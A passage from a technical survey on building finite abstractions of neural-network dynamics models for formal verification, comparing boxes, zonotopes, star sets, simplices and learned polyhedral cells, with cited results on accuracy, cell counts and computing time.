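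| Splitting | Two boxes | Two overlapping zonotopes, or many parallelotopes | Two star sets |
| Filling space without gaps | Always possible | Only with special shapes | Possible, but the cuts need a plan |

Each layer of a network applies an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. A star set with centre $c$ and basis $V$ gets the new centre $Wc + b$ and the new basis $WV$, and its constraints stay the same. Zonotopes work the same way. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, notes that this takes less computation than mapping a polytope stored as a list of inequalities. A box usually becomes slanted, so interval methods have to enclose it in a new box at every layer.

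Suppose a ReLU neuron's input $x$ ranges over $[\ell, u]$, with $\ell < 0 < u$. Zonotope methods enclose the graph of $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in a parallelogram of area $-\ell u$. Tran and colleagues keep the parallelogram's upper edge but replace its lower edge with two constraints, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, which gives a triangle with half the area. Each such neuron adds one variable and three constraints to the star set.

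For cell $B$ of the four-cell model, interval bounds gave the enclosure $[2.1, 3.3]$. A zonotope gives $[2.5, 3.1]$, which still extends past 3 and so keeps the false edge to $D$. A star set gives the exact image, $[2.5, 2.9]$. The star set keeps both lower constraints, so unlike linear bounds it needs no choice of $\alpha$.

Star sets can also represent a ReLU network's image exactly. The algorithm cuts the set where a neuron's input is zero, sets that neuron's output to zero on the negative side, and continues with both pieces. With $N$ neurons this can produce $2^N$ star sets, although Tran and colleagues report that the actual number is usually much smaller. Fewer neuron inputs tend to change sign on a smaller cell. If only two do, the cell's exact image consists of at most four star sets.

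In tests on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method running on several processor cores was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, an earlier exact solver. The triangle method was 118 times as fast as Reluplex without parallel processing, and it verified many properties for which a zonotope method was too loose. These tests checked properties of the networks' outputs rather than building abstractions, but they used the same kind of enclosure an abstraction needs.

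The verification tool *NNV* (2020) implements the star-set methods. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also describes a relaxed version, whose parameter $\beta$ controls how far the enclosure may exceed the exact set. At $\beta = 0$, this version is the same as the triangle method.

**Intersection with a cell.** Two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap on every axis. A star set overlaps a box with corners $a$ and $b$ if some $\alpha$ satisfies both $C\alpha \le d$ and $a \le c + V\alpha \le b$. Finding out whether such an $\alpha$ exists is a linear program, a problem with only linear constraints and a linear objective. The test for a zonotope generally requires one too.

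Deciding whether to add an edge only requires knowing whether an image intersects a cell, but some methods also use the intersection itself. The safe test for removing self-loops, described earlier, repeatedly keeps the part of an image that is still inside the cell. Intersecting a star set with a halfspace $Hx \le g$, the set of points on one side of a plane, only adds the constraint $HV\alpha \le g - Hc$. Cutting a zonotope this way can make it asymmetric, so that it is no longer a zonotope. For example, cutting one corner off a square leaves a pentagon, which would have to be enclosed in a larger zonotope before the next step.

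**Splitting.** A cut across one axis turns a box into two boxes with no overlap. A star set can be split along any plane, also without overlap, though each piece stores an extra constraint. We can split a zonotope by halving one generator and shifting the centre both ways, but the pieces overlap if there are more generators than dimensions. For a regular octagon, which has four generators, each piece has 75% of the original area, and the two pieces share half of the octagon.

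One can also divide a zonotope into parallelotopes without overlap, one for each set of $n$ independent generators. The octagon gives six pieces, but a zonotope with 20 generators in four dimensions can give 4,845. Ren, Jungers and Dimarogonas (2024), in *Zonotope-based Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, warn that such subdivisions can require a great deal of computation and say that it is unknown how to apply them to constrained zonotopes.

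**Filling space.** Boxes fill a larger box without gaps, and still do after any number of cuts. Parallelotopes also fill space, but no convex polygon with more than six sides can tile the plane. A two-dimensional zonotope with four or more generator directions has at least eight sides, so copies of it can't form a partition. Star sets can represent any convex polytope, so they can store the cells of a partition, but another method must set the boundaries.

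### What boxing a rotated square costs

Suppose a model rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin, and the cells are unit squares. The image of a cell is a unit square standing on one corner. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has sides of length $\sqrt{2}$, so it has twice the area of the image.

For any convex image in two dimensions, the Minkowski sum used earlier gives an average number of successors of

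$$\frac{\text{area of image}}{\eta_1\eta_2} + \frac{w_1}{\eta_1} + \frac{w_2}{\eta_2} + 1,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the widths of the image along the axes. The exact image meets $1 + 2\sqrt{2} + 1 = 4.83$ cells on average, and the box meets $2 + 2\sqrt{2} + 1 = 5.83$. Only the area term differs, because the box has the same widths as the image. In two dimensions, the average number of spurious successors therefore equals the area of the box's empty corners divided by the area of a cell.

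Making all the cells smaller doesn't change this number, but the angle of rotation does. For square cells the gap is $|\sin 2\theta|$, which is largest at 45 degrees and only 0.17 at 5 degrees. A model with a short time step may rotate each cell so little that boxes are good enough.

Thin cells make the gap larger. If the longer side is $\rho$ times the shorter one, the gap is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho + 1/\rho)\,|\sin 2\theta|$. At 45 degrees, this gives the following averages.

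| Proportions of the cell | Exact image | Box around it | Spurious successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4.83 | 5.83 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 6.42 | 8.54 | 2.13 |
| 10 to 1 | 10.56 | 15.61 | 5.05 |
| 100 to 1 | 74.13 | 124.14 | 50.01 |

Most of the increase is in real successors, because a long cell that turns sideways crosses many others. Exact images remove at most about 41% of the edges here, however thin the cells are. If thin cells fit the dynamics badly, changing their proportions is better than improving the image shape.

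The gap also grows with dimension. If a model rotates four variables in two separate pairs, by 45 degrees each, the averages for the pairs multiply, giving $4.83^2 = 23.3$ successors for exact images and $5.83^2 = 34.0$ for boxes. If the rotation instead mixes all four variables equally, so that each new coordinate is half a signed sum of the old ones, the exact image meets 30 cells on average and the box meets 81. In that case 63% of the box's edges are spurious, even though the box matches the range of every variable.

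### The price of an exact test

In the last example, an algorithm that uses exact images would start with the 81 cells that meet the box and solve a linear program for each, leaving 30 edges. It would have to repeat this for every cell. At one millisecond each, linear programs for the 30 billion transitions in Weber and colleagues' double-pendulum abstraction would take almost a year on a single processor.

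Filtering with a simpler shape first reduces the number of linear programs to solve. *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* does this by using zonotopes as a filter before star sets. When building edges, a program could discard a cell if some direction separates it from a zonotope containing the image, and solve the linear program only for the remaining cells. If a box containing the image lies inside a single cell, no further test is needed.

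When all cells have the same size and the image has few generators, one can avoid linear programs. For the rotated square, the Minkowski sum of image and cell is an octagon, and a cell meets the image exactly when its centre lies in the octagon. Checking this takes four pairs of comparisons. In four dimensions, the check takes up to 56 pairs for a parallelotope image and up to 560 for an image with 12 generators. If cells differ in size, the program must compute a separate sum for each size, so this shortcut is less useful on a nonuniform partition.

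A single hybrid zonotope can represent a ReLU network's whole image, even when that image isn't convex. Some of its coefficients can only be $-1$ or $1$, which lets it combine many convex pieces. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses this to represent a network exactly, and notes that star sets have similar expressive power. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) lists formulas for intersections, unions and set differences, all of which are again hybrid zonotopes. But checking whether the result is empty is harder. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) solves a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take only discrete values. In the worst case, the solver must try every combination of those values.

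Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply hybrid zonotopes to a trained dynamics model. One recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory between steps, models the physical system, and another controls it. They compute the set of all pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ where the model moves from state $x_1$ at step 1 to state $x_t$ at step $t$.

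For a model without memory, a finite abstraction could use the set of all pairs of a state and the next state. There is a real edge from $P$ to $Q$ exactly when some pair has its first state in $P$ and its second in $Q$. The program would build the set once and then test every possible edge against it. Many neurons change sign somewhere in the whole state space, though, and each of them adds a discrete variable. Building a separate set for each cell takes more work at the start but leaves fewer discrete variables in each test. In a recurrent model, the next state also depends on the memory, so cells in $x$ alone don't determine the possible successors.

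Zhang and Xu keep the number of discrete variables within a limit by relaxing some of the neurons that change sign, which they rank by the area of their ReLU triangles. The same ranking could help in choosing which neurons to treat exactly on each cell of an abstraction.

### Turning the grid

Changing the cells can help more than improving the images. For example, a linear model whose matrix has rows $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ stretches states by a factor of 1.5 along one diagonal and halves them along the other. If we turn the grid by 45 degrees, the image of each square cell is a box aligned with the grid.

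| Cells | Image | Successors | Of which spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright squares | Box | 6.25 | 1.5 |
| Upright squares | Exact | 4.75 | 0 |
| Squares turned by 45 degrees | Box | 3.75 | 0 |

Rotating the grid removes the spurious edges and one real edge per cell, without solving any linear programs. Changing the proportions of axis-aligned boxes could not do this, because squares already have the best proportions here.

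An invertible linear change of coordinates takes little extra work for a neural dynamics model. If $y = Tx$, the model in the new coordinates is $y' = Tf(T^{-1}y)$, so we can multiply the first layer's weights by $T^{-1}$ and the last layer's by $T$, and use the same verifier as before. Box cells in $y$ are parallelotopes in $x$, so they still fill space and split with simple cuts. The change of coordinates can also align the cells with correlated noise. However, the cell boundaries no longer line up with the edge of the state space, or with targets and obstacles that are boxes in the original coordinates.

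A linear change is not enough for a model that moves states in circles. In the harmonic oscillator from earlier, a grid of unit squares left no safe cell. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* solves this with polar coordinates, which describe a point by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance stays constant, so a state never leaves its ring of cells, and no cell outside the obstacle's rings becomes unsafe.

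The paper applies this idea to three control systems with known dynamics. For each system, it computes a shield, which is a set of allowed actions that keeps the system safe while a learning algorithm chooses among them.

| System | Cells in original coordinates | Cells in new coordinates | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s to 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min to 1.3 s |
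| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s to 0.24 s |

The bouncing ball shows the largest gain. Its new coordinates are mechanical energy and velocity, and energy stays constant while the ball is in free fall. Using energy and position instead marks every cell as unsafe, because energy and position don't determine whether the ball is moving up or down. A change of coordinates should therefore give different states different coordinates.

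The satellite and ball transformations relied on knowing a conserved quantity. For the pole, the researchers ran the safety analysis for three steps on a coarse grid and fitted a cubic curve to the boundary between safe and unsafe states. This method can work without physical insight, but the resulting grid is specific to one property.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The researchers chose grid sizes by eye so that the original and transformed shields looked similar. Their software also finds transitions from sampled states, so it can miss some. Guaranteed reachability analysis of the ball had taken 41 hours on the original grid, compared with 19 minutes for sampling. A trained model may also not conserve energy exactly even if the physical system does, in which case states that should stay in one ring would drift into neighbouring rings.

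### Zonotopes and ellipsoids as cells

If cells may overlap, they don't need to fit together. Ren and colleagues build such a cover out of zonotopes:

1. Choose more than $n$ centres in the state space.
2. Connect each centre to at least $n$ neighbours in independent directions, and use half of each connecting vector as a generator.
3. Fill any gaps with constrained zonotopes.
4. Enlarge every cell by a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ so that neighbours overlap.

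The test case is a vehicle with known dynamics that has to visit several regions across four rooms. The cover has only 18 cells. An edge between two cells means that they overlap and no obstacle separates them, but it doesn't guarantee that the vehicle can move from one to the other. The graph can therefore be used to plan a route, but each cell on the route still needs a finer abstraction inside it.

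For the comparison, Ren and colleagues built these finer abstractions as ordinary grids, using the method of an existing tool, SCOTS. They needed six cells.

| | Six local grids together | One grid for the whole space |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 215 million | 218 million |
| Time to build the abstraction | 851 s | 1,425 s |
| Time to compute the controller | 351 s | 6,015 s |

They attribute the savings partly to smaller numbers of transitions. Each local grid has far fewer transitions than the global one, but the six together have almost as many. Most of the time saved came from solving six small control problems instead of one large one, and from requiring the vehicle to stay put only in the last cell. The experiment supports dividing a task into stages, but it provides little evidence about whether zonotopes are better cells than boxes, because the finer grids were made of boxes.

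Calbert, Egidio and Jungers (2024), in *Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells*, go further and choose each cell's shape by optimisation. Their cells are ellipsoids,

$$\{x : (x-c)^\top P\,(x-c) \le 1\},$$

where the matrix $P$ sets the lengths and directions of the axes. The method works backwards from the target. It picks a point $c$, finds the nearest existing cell, and looks for a large ellipsoid around $c$ together with a controller that steers all of it into that cell. A semidefinite program finds both at once, balancing the size of the ellipsoid against the cost of the move. If the new cell touches an obstacle, the program shrinks it, and the same controller still works.

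Every transition then has one guaranteed destination, so the graph is deterministic. In a test with two state variables and known nonlinear dynamics, the method found its first solution in 18 seconds with 8 cells and 7 transitions. But large cells gave a looser guarantee on cost. For one starting point, the guaranteed total cost was 1,732 and the actual total cost was 1,337. Continuing the search with smaller cells lowered these to 992 and 875.

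Eight cells were enough because they only had to connect one starting region to one target. A grid over the whole space could be used for many other tasks, so comparing only the numbers of cells would be unfair. The method also depends on feedback control to steer the states of a cell back together and keep images small, so it could not make the graph of an uncontrolled model deterministic.

To use the method, a neural dynamics model would need a smooth activation function such as tanh, because the program bounds the linearisation error using the rate at which the Jacobian changes. The program also has constraints for all $2^n$ corners of the box that encloses this error, so it grows quickly with the number of state variables even if the number of cells does not.

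### When a state lies in several cells

Overlapping cells can make the graph simpler. Suppose a one-dimensional model halves distances, so the image of a unit cell has length 0.5. In a partition into unit cells, that image meets 1.5 cells on average. If we instead place a unit cell every 0.5, each image fits inside at least one cell. A single edge to that cell is enough for soundness, because the cell contains every possible next state. This requires twice as many cells, or $2^n$ times as many in $n$ dimensions.

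Enlarging cells also has a drawback, because larger cells have larger images and so may gain successors. With Ren and colleagues' setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, each cell's volume grows by a factor of $1.2^n$, which is 1.7 in three dimensions and 2.1 in four.

Overlapping cells also cause a problem for control, because two cells that contain the same state may prescribe different actions for it. If one cell's controller sends the state to a second cell, and the second cell's controller sends it back, the system could alternate between the two cells and never reach its target, even though each transition is correct.

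Calbert and colleagues prevent this by giving each cell a value, an upper bound on the remaining cost of reaching the target. Among the cells that contain the current state, the controller uses the one with the lowest value. Each move leads to a cell with a lower value, and switching to another cell that contains the new state can only lower it. The controller therefore can't cycle, and it doesn't need to store which cells it has visited. Ren and colleagues use the overlaps to pass control along a planned sequence of cells, where the target in each cell is the part it shares with the next. If a route visits the same cell twice for different purposes, the controller has to store which stage it has reached.

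Finding the cells that contain a state also takes time. On a regular grid, the controller divides each coordinate by the side length. In a partition made by repeated cuts, it makes one comparison at each cut that leads to the cell, or about 20 for a million cells if the cuts are balanced. With overlapping ellipsoids, it may have to evaluate a quadratic expression for every cell, and with zonotopes it may have to solve a linear program for each. A coarse grid can narrow the candidates first.

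For models with noise, a cover also complicates the probabilities. If two cells overlap, a next state in the shared part counts towards both, so the probabilities of moving to each cell can add up to more than 1, while in an IMDP they must add up to 1. One solution is to assign each shared region to a single cell when computing probabilities, but the destinations then form a partition again, often with more complicated shapes than boxes.

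## When are simplices or learned polyhedra better cells?

In $n$ dimensions, a simplex has $n+1$ corners and a box has $2^n$. With six state variables, a program can run the model at the 7 corners of a simplex instead of the 64 corners of a box, and those 7 values determine an affine approximation of the model on the whole simplex. However, it takes many simplices to fill a box. A small neural network can also learn polyhedral cells from the dynamics, which may produce fewer cells.

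### Interpolating from the corners

Every point $x$ of a simplex with corners $v_0, \dots, v_n$ is a weighted average $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$ for exactly one choice of weights. Exactly one affine function therefore agrees with the model $f$ at the corners, and its value at $x$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i f(v_i)$. Girard and Martin (2011) rely on this in *Synthesis for Constrained Nonlinear Systems Using Hybridization and Robust Controllers on Simplices*. On a box, usually no affine function agrees with the model at every corner. For example, $x_1x_2$ has the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 at the corners of the unit square, but an affine function that is zero at three of them is also zero at the fourth.

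The interpolated values fill the convex hull of the $n+1$ corner images. If the model differs from the interpolation by at most $\sigma$ in each output, the model's image of the simplex lies in this hull enlarged by $\sigma$ along every axis. Computing an enclosure therefore requires $n+1$ runs of the model and a bound on $\sigma$.

For smooth functions, Singh, Shen and Yong (2018), in *Mesh-Based Affine Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems with Tighter Bounds*, use the bound

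$$\sigma \le \tfrac{1}{2} M r^2, \qquad r \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{2(n+1)}}\;\delta.$$

Here $M$ bounds the second derivative in any direction, $r$ is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the simplex, and $\delta$ is the simplex's diameter, the length of its longest edge. Halving every edge of the simplex divides the bound by four. Girard and Martin use $\tfrac12 M\delta^2$, which is at least three times as large in two dimensions.

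### What replaces the bound at a kink

The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists, but setting $M = 0$ would give $\sigma = 0$, which is false on any simplex that a kink crosses. On cell $B$ of the four-cell model, for example, $f(1) = 2.5$ and $f(2) = 2.9$, so the interpolation gives 2.7 at the kink at 1.5, where the true value is 2.9.

For Lipschitz functions, Singh and colleagues use $\sigma \le Lr$ instead. On $B$ this gives $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, twice the true error. We can tighten the bound by first subtracting an affine function from the model, which leaves the error unchanged because the interpolation changes by the same amount. The slopes on $B$ are 0.8 and 0, so subtracting $0.4x$ leaves slopes of 0.4 and $-0.4$ and lowers the bound to 0.2, the true error. For larger networks, we can get the range of slopes from intervals on the Jacobian.

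Even with the exact $\sigma$, interpolation gives $B$ the enclosure $[2.3, 3.1]$, which keeps the false edge to $D$. Linear bounds with $\alpha = 1$ removed that edge. Interpolation does worse in this case because it adds the largest error at every point, even at the corners, where the actual error is zero.

If a kink crosses a simplex, halving the simplex only halves the Lipschitz bound on the error. But the error is zero if the same neurons are active at all the corners, and checking this takes far fewer evaluations on a simplex than on a box.

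### A cube contains up to n! simplices

The standard way to divide a cube into simplices uses one simplex for each order of the coordinates. For example, one simplex contains the points of the unit cube with $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$. Sorting a state's coordinates therefore identifies a simplex that contains it, but the cube has $n!$ simplices. Some subdivisions use fewer, such as one that cuts a three-dimensional cube into five tetrahedra instead of six.

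| | $n = 2$ | $n = 4$ | $n = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of a box | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Corners of a simplex | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Simplices per cube | 2 | 24 | 720 |
| Simplices on a grid with 10 cubes per axis | 200 | 240,000 | 720,000,000 |
| Error bound compared with cubes of equal volume | 2 times | 4.9 times | 9.0 times |

The last row compares the smooth error bound on these simplices with the bound for a tangent plane at the centre of a small cube. Every simplex in the standard subdivision contains the cube's main diagonal, so the smallest ball around the simplex is also the smallest ball around the cube. Both error bounds are therefore $Mnh^2/8$ for a cube of side $h$. Cutting the cube into simplices does not change this bound, but cutting it into the same number of smaller cubes would reduce it.

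Simplices can also have more successors. If a two-dimensional model only shifts states, the image of a square meets four squares on average. If a diagonal divides each square into two triangles, the image of a triangle meets five triangles on average.

Refining only part of the space can also force us to cut simplices outside that part. In a triangulation, as Girard and Martin define it, two simplices may meet only in a face whose corners belong to both. If we cut one triangle at the midpoint of an edge, we must also cut the neighbour that shares the edge, or the two interpolations will disagree along it. In the standard subdivision of a cube, the longest edge of each simplex is the cube's main diagonal, so cutting it in one simplex means cutting all 24 simplices in four dimensions, or all 720 in six. A finite abstraction remains sound when the interpolations disagree, but methods that need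 a continuous approximation or controller require them to match.

Badly shaped simplices increase the number of cells needed for a given error bound. Take $f(x) = x_1^2$ on the triangle with corners $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$. The error bound is 1. Moving the third corner to $(0,1)$ gives a triangle with 100 times the area and the same error bound. The interpolation on the thin triangle is $1 - 100x_2$, which changes steeply with $x_2$ even though $f$ doesn't depend on $x_2$.

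### Orienting simplices by curvature

A thin simplex is useful when the model hardly curves along the simplex's long direction. In *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Maler (2014) describes a method that uses the curvature of $f$ to construct and orient simplices. The idea, which Singh and colleagues also mention, is to measure the simplex in coordinates where curvature is similar in every direction.

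Suppose the second derivative is at most 100 in one direction and at most 1 in the perpendicular direction. Stretching a well-proportioned triangle tenfold in the direction of low curvature leaves the error bound unchanged, so each cell covers ten times the area. Unlike an axis-aligned box, a triangle can be stretched in any direction. A single tanh neuron $\tanh(w \cdot x)$ curves only along $w$, so its cells could be long in the $n-1$ directions perpendicular to $w$. A wide network has neurons with many different $w$, and the gain depends on whether a few of them account for most of the curvature within a cell.

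The method Maler describes builds each simplex around the set of states reached so far and replaces it when the set leaves. The simplices overlap and are built only where trajectories go, whereas a fixed partition has to suit the whole state space. Maler considers fixed grids impractical beyond three dimensions for this kind of reachability analysis, partly because a set can leave one cube for exponentially many neighbours.

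### Controlling a pendulum through simplices

Girard and Martin use simplices to design controllers for systems with known differential equations. They build on hybridization, which *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems* (Asarin, Dang and Girard, 2007) describes as dividing the state space into regions and replacing the dynamics in each with simpler dynamics. Unlike a finite abstraction, which keeps only the transitions between regions, a hybridization keeps the continuous motion inside each region.

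Girard and Martin approximate the dynamics in each simplex with affine dynamics plus a disturbance large enough to cover the approximation error. To stop trajectories from leaving through a facet, the velocity must point inwards everywhere on it, and because the dynamics are affine, checking the facet's $n$ corners is enough. An affine controller is also fixed by its values at the $n+1$ corners of the simplex. The algorithm starts from the target and repeatedly adds a neighbouring simplex if some choice of inputs at its corners forces every trajectory out through a facet that leads towards the target.

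They tested this on a pendulum mounted on a cart. The controller had to swing the pendulum upright and hold it there by accelerating the cart. The table gives the running time and whether the algorithm found a controller.

| Acceleration limit | 800 simplices | 3,200 | 7,200 | 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 s, no | 176 s, yes | 591 s, yes | 1,263 s, yes |
| 3 | 6 s, no | 102 s, yes | 330 s, yes | 631 s, yes |
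| 4 | 14 s, yes | 90 s, yes | 251 s, yes | 531 s, yes |

Girard and Martin report that a method based on finite abstractions had taken about as long as theirs on the same problem, so simplices were not clearly faster. They recommend their method only for systems with few variables.

The facet argument also depends on continuous time. A neural dynamics model moves in steps, so a state can jump over a facet and land several simplices away. The program then has to enclose the image and intersect it with the cells as usual.

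### Simplices inside a box

Singh and colleagues get the benefit of interpolation without using simplices as cells. Their cells are boxes, and the simplices only serve to prove an error bound:

1. Place a grid of points in the box and evaluate the known dynamics at each.
2. Solve a linear program for an upper and a lower affine function that enclose the dynamics at all these points, with the smallest possible gap.
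3. Move the two functions apart by the interpolation error $\sigma$ of the small simplices between grid points, so that they enclose the dynamics everywhere in the box.
4. If the gap is still larger than the required accuracy, halve the box along every axis and repeat.

They tried different formulas for $\sigma$ on the function $x\cos y$. The table shows how many boxes each formula needed.

| Information used for $\sigma$ | Accuracy 0.2 | Accuracy 0.1 | Accuracy 0.05 |
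|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity only | 784 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Lipschitz constant | 256 | 976 | 3,376 |
| Largest gradient | 232 | 688 | 1,024 |
| Largest second derivative | 64 | 232 | 256 |
| Earlier method, Lipschitz constant | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

For a differentiable function, the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient, so the second and third rows should agree. They differ because the constant in the Lipschitz row was about 1.4 times too large. The second-derivative formula doesn't apply at the kinks of a ReLU network. Without it, an accuracy of 0.05 would require four times as many boxes with a sharp Lipschitz constant and 13 times as many with the looser one. The increase would be smaller for a network with few kinks, because interpolation is exact away from them.

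A finer grid inside each box lowers $\sigma$ without adding cells, but in six dimensions, ten points per axis means a million points per box.

### Learning the cells with a network

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, let a neural network choose the polyhedra. They start from known differential equations $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and train a small ReLU network $N$ to approximate $f$:

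1. Train $N$ on sampled states.
2. Ask a solver for a state where $N$ and $f$ differ by more than $\epsilon$.
3. If the solver finds one, add it and nearby states to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, divide the state space into the regions where $N$ is affine.

Each region corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive neurons. A network with 30 hidden neurons has about a billion possible patterns, but most never occur, so the program goes through the neurons one at a time and follows only patterns that some state can produce. The resulting model has affine dynamics in each region, with a disturbance of size $\epsilon$, so every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of the model.

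Abate and colleagues compared these regions with a mesh of equal simplices, using the interpolation method of Asarin and colleagues. They repeated each training experiment ten times. A run succeeded if it reached a certified error of 0.5 within 300 seconds, and the averages include only successful runs.

| System | Simplices | Error bound | Learned regions, average | Certified error, average | Success |
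|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine, 2 variables | 8 | 1.33 | 9 | 0.11 | 100% |
| | 32 | 0.33 | 27 | 0.077 | 100% |
| | 128 | 0.083 | 61 | 0.058 | 100% |
| Steam governor, 3 variables | 24 | 3.58 | 27 | 0.27 | 100% |
| | 192 | 0.89 | 236 | 0.18 | 100% |
| Exponential, 2 variables | 8 | 13.7 | 9 | 0.29 | 50% |
| | 32 | 3.44 | 30 | 0.19 | 90% |
| | 128 | 0.86 | 75 | 0.15 | 100% |

With about nine regions, the learned partition's error is 12 times smaller than the mesh's on the jet engine and 47 times smaller on the exponential system. But the mesh errors in the table come from a general formula based on the size of the simplices, while a solver checked the network's error against the actual equations. The jet engine's only nonlinear term is $-1.5x^2 - 0.5x^3$, so we can calculate the mesh's actual error directly. It is 0.56, 0.16 and 0.044 for the three meshes, about half the values in the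 table.

The mesh is also a weak baseline. Because the nonlinear term depends on $x$ alone, dividing the other variable does not reduce the error. Eight vertical strips, each 0.25 wide, have the same error as the 128 triangles, 0.044, which is lower than the network's average error with 61 regions. The exponential system is also nonlinear in only one variable. The comparison therefore shows that learned regions can outperform equal simplices, but well-proportioned boxes might do as well or better.

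Adding regions to a learned partition also reduces its error less predictably than adding triangles to a mesh. Using four times as many triangles divides the mesh's error by four. Going from 9 to 61 learned regions roughly halved the error on the jet engine, and errors in single runs with the smallest network ranged from 0.04 to 0.22. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that a fine enough mesh would have a smaller error than the learned partition, but it would have too many regions for their verification tool.

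Most of the computing time goes into certification. For the jet engine, training took 19 seconds, certification 194 and the safety proof 1.8 seconds. Flow\*, an established tool that works on the equations directly, took 1.3 seconds in total. The learned model was more useful where Flow\* failed, including on systems whose derivatives are unbounded.

### Constant, affine and smooth approximations

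*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three kinds of approximating network. Step activations in the last hidden layer make the velocity constant in each region, and ReLU makes it affine. Sigmoid activations give one smooth function with no regions. The table shows averages for three of the test systems. The error is summed over all variables, and the last column gives the time needed to compute the states reachable within one second.

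| System | Approximation | Error | Regions | Total time (s) | Reachable set (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2, 2 variables | Constant | 1.97 | 73.4 | 33 | 16 |
| | Affine | 0.12 | 23.8 | 86 | 4.4 |
| | Smooth | 0.08 | 1 | 368 | 266 |
| Water tank, 4 variables | Constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 232 | 16 |
| | Affine | 0.80 | 8.1 | 21 | 0.13 |
| | Smooth | 0.35 | 1 | 133 | 30 |
| Neural network, 2 variables | Constant | 1.83 | 63.1 | 70 | 1.6 |
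| | Affine | 0.20 | 5.8 | 18 | 0.04 |
| | Smooth | 0.20 | 1 | 127 | 77 |

Affine regions gave a much smaller error than constant ones, usually with fewer regions, and their reachable sets took the least time to compute. Gradient descent doesn't work on step functions, so Edwards and colleagues trained the constant version with a search method that does poorly in higher dimensions. On the water tank, the search found hardly any regions.

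They also extended the affine version to a water tank with six variables, which needed 16 regions on average. This is weak evidence about harder six-dimensional systems, because the only nonlinear term in either water tank is the square root of a single variable.

On the Non-Lipschitz 2 system, computing a separate error bound for each region cut the affine version's average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and raised the number of successful reachability computations from three to six out of ten. Certification took only two seconds longer. A finite abstraction could also use separate bounds, so that one badly approximated region doesn't loosen the enclosures of all the others.

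### If the original is itself a network

The neural network in the last table is the only trained model in these two studies; all the other systems have known differential equations. Edwards and colleagues trained the original network, with three hidden layers of tanh neurons, on data from a two-variable system, and then approximated it with a much smaller one. Flow\* took 205 seconds to analyse the original directly, while the affine version took 18 seconds, including training and certification. The affine version adds an error of 0.20, which limits how finely it is useful to divide the state space.

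We may not need to learn polyhedra for a ReLU model, because its affine regions can serve as cells with no approximation error. The four-cell model is affine on $[0, 1.5]$ and on $[1.5, 4]$. Adding a cut at 3 to separate the unsafe region $D$ gives three cells, all of which map into the second, $[1.5, 3)$. The graph therefore has three edges, each matching a real transition, and it proves that no trajectory starting outside $D$ enters it.

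This example is unusually favourable. Affine regions remove the looseness of the bounds, but a large region can still have a wide image that meets many cells. A purely linear model has only one region, so its graph would be a single node with an edge to itself. A hybridization avoids this problem by keeping the affine dynamics inside each region, but a finite abstraction discards those dynamics, so it needs further cuts.

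The number of regions can also be too large. A single hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons can divide the plane into 2,081 regions, a four-dimensional space into 679,121, and a six-dimensional one into about 83 million. Approximating such a model with a smaller network reduces the count. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* applies its certification method to this kind of compression, and also to systems with up to seven dimensions. Its Taylor expansions let it handle larger systems than the solver of Abate and colleagues, which must work with nonlinear equations. If the original and smaller networks both use ReLU, the expansions are unnecessary, because we can join the networks into one that outputs their difference and use a verifier to bound it.

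For models with noise, *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* proposes learning polyhedral cells for an IMDP in the same way, with a training loss that penalises the linearisation error. The aim is to use fewer and better-shaped cells than a rectangular partition. But transition probabilities are harder to compute for polyhedra. If the noise is Gaussian and independent in each variable, the probability of landing in a box is a product of $n$ one-dimensional probabilities. A slanted polyhedron generally has no such formula, so the program has to integrate numerically with a guaranteed error bound or use looser probability intervals.

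## What have nonuniform cells achieved on trained dynamics models?

Few studies build a finite abstraction of a neural network that serves as the dynamics model. Adams and colleagues used nonuniform cells to design controllers for networks with up to five state variables, and Yang and colleagues described models of handwriting with fewer than 30 cells. Neither group tested a uniform grid on the same model, so their results show that nonuniform cells work on trained models but not how many fewer cells they need than a uniform grid.

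### Boxes in coordinates that make the noise round

Before making any cuts, Adams and colleagues change coordinates so that the Gaussian noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. They rotate the axes to line up with the noise and then measure each variable in standard deviations. If the network predicts the point $z$ in these coordinates, the probability of landing in a box with sides $[a_i, b_i]$ is

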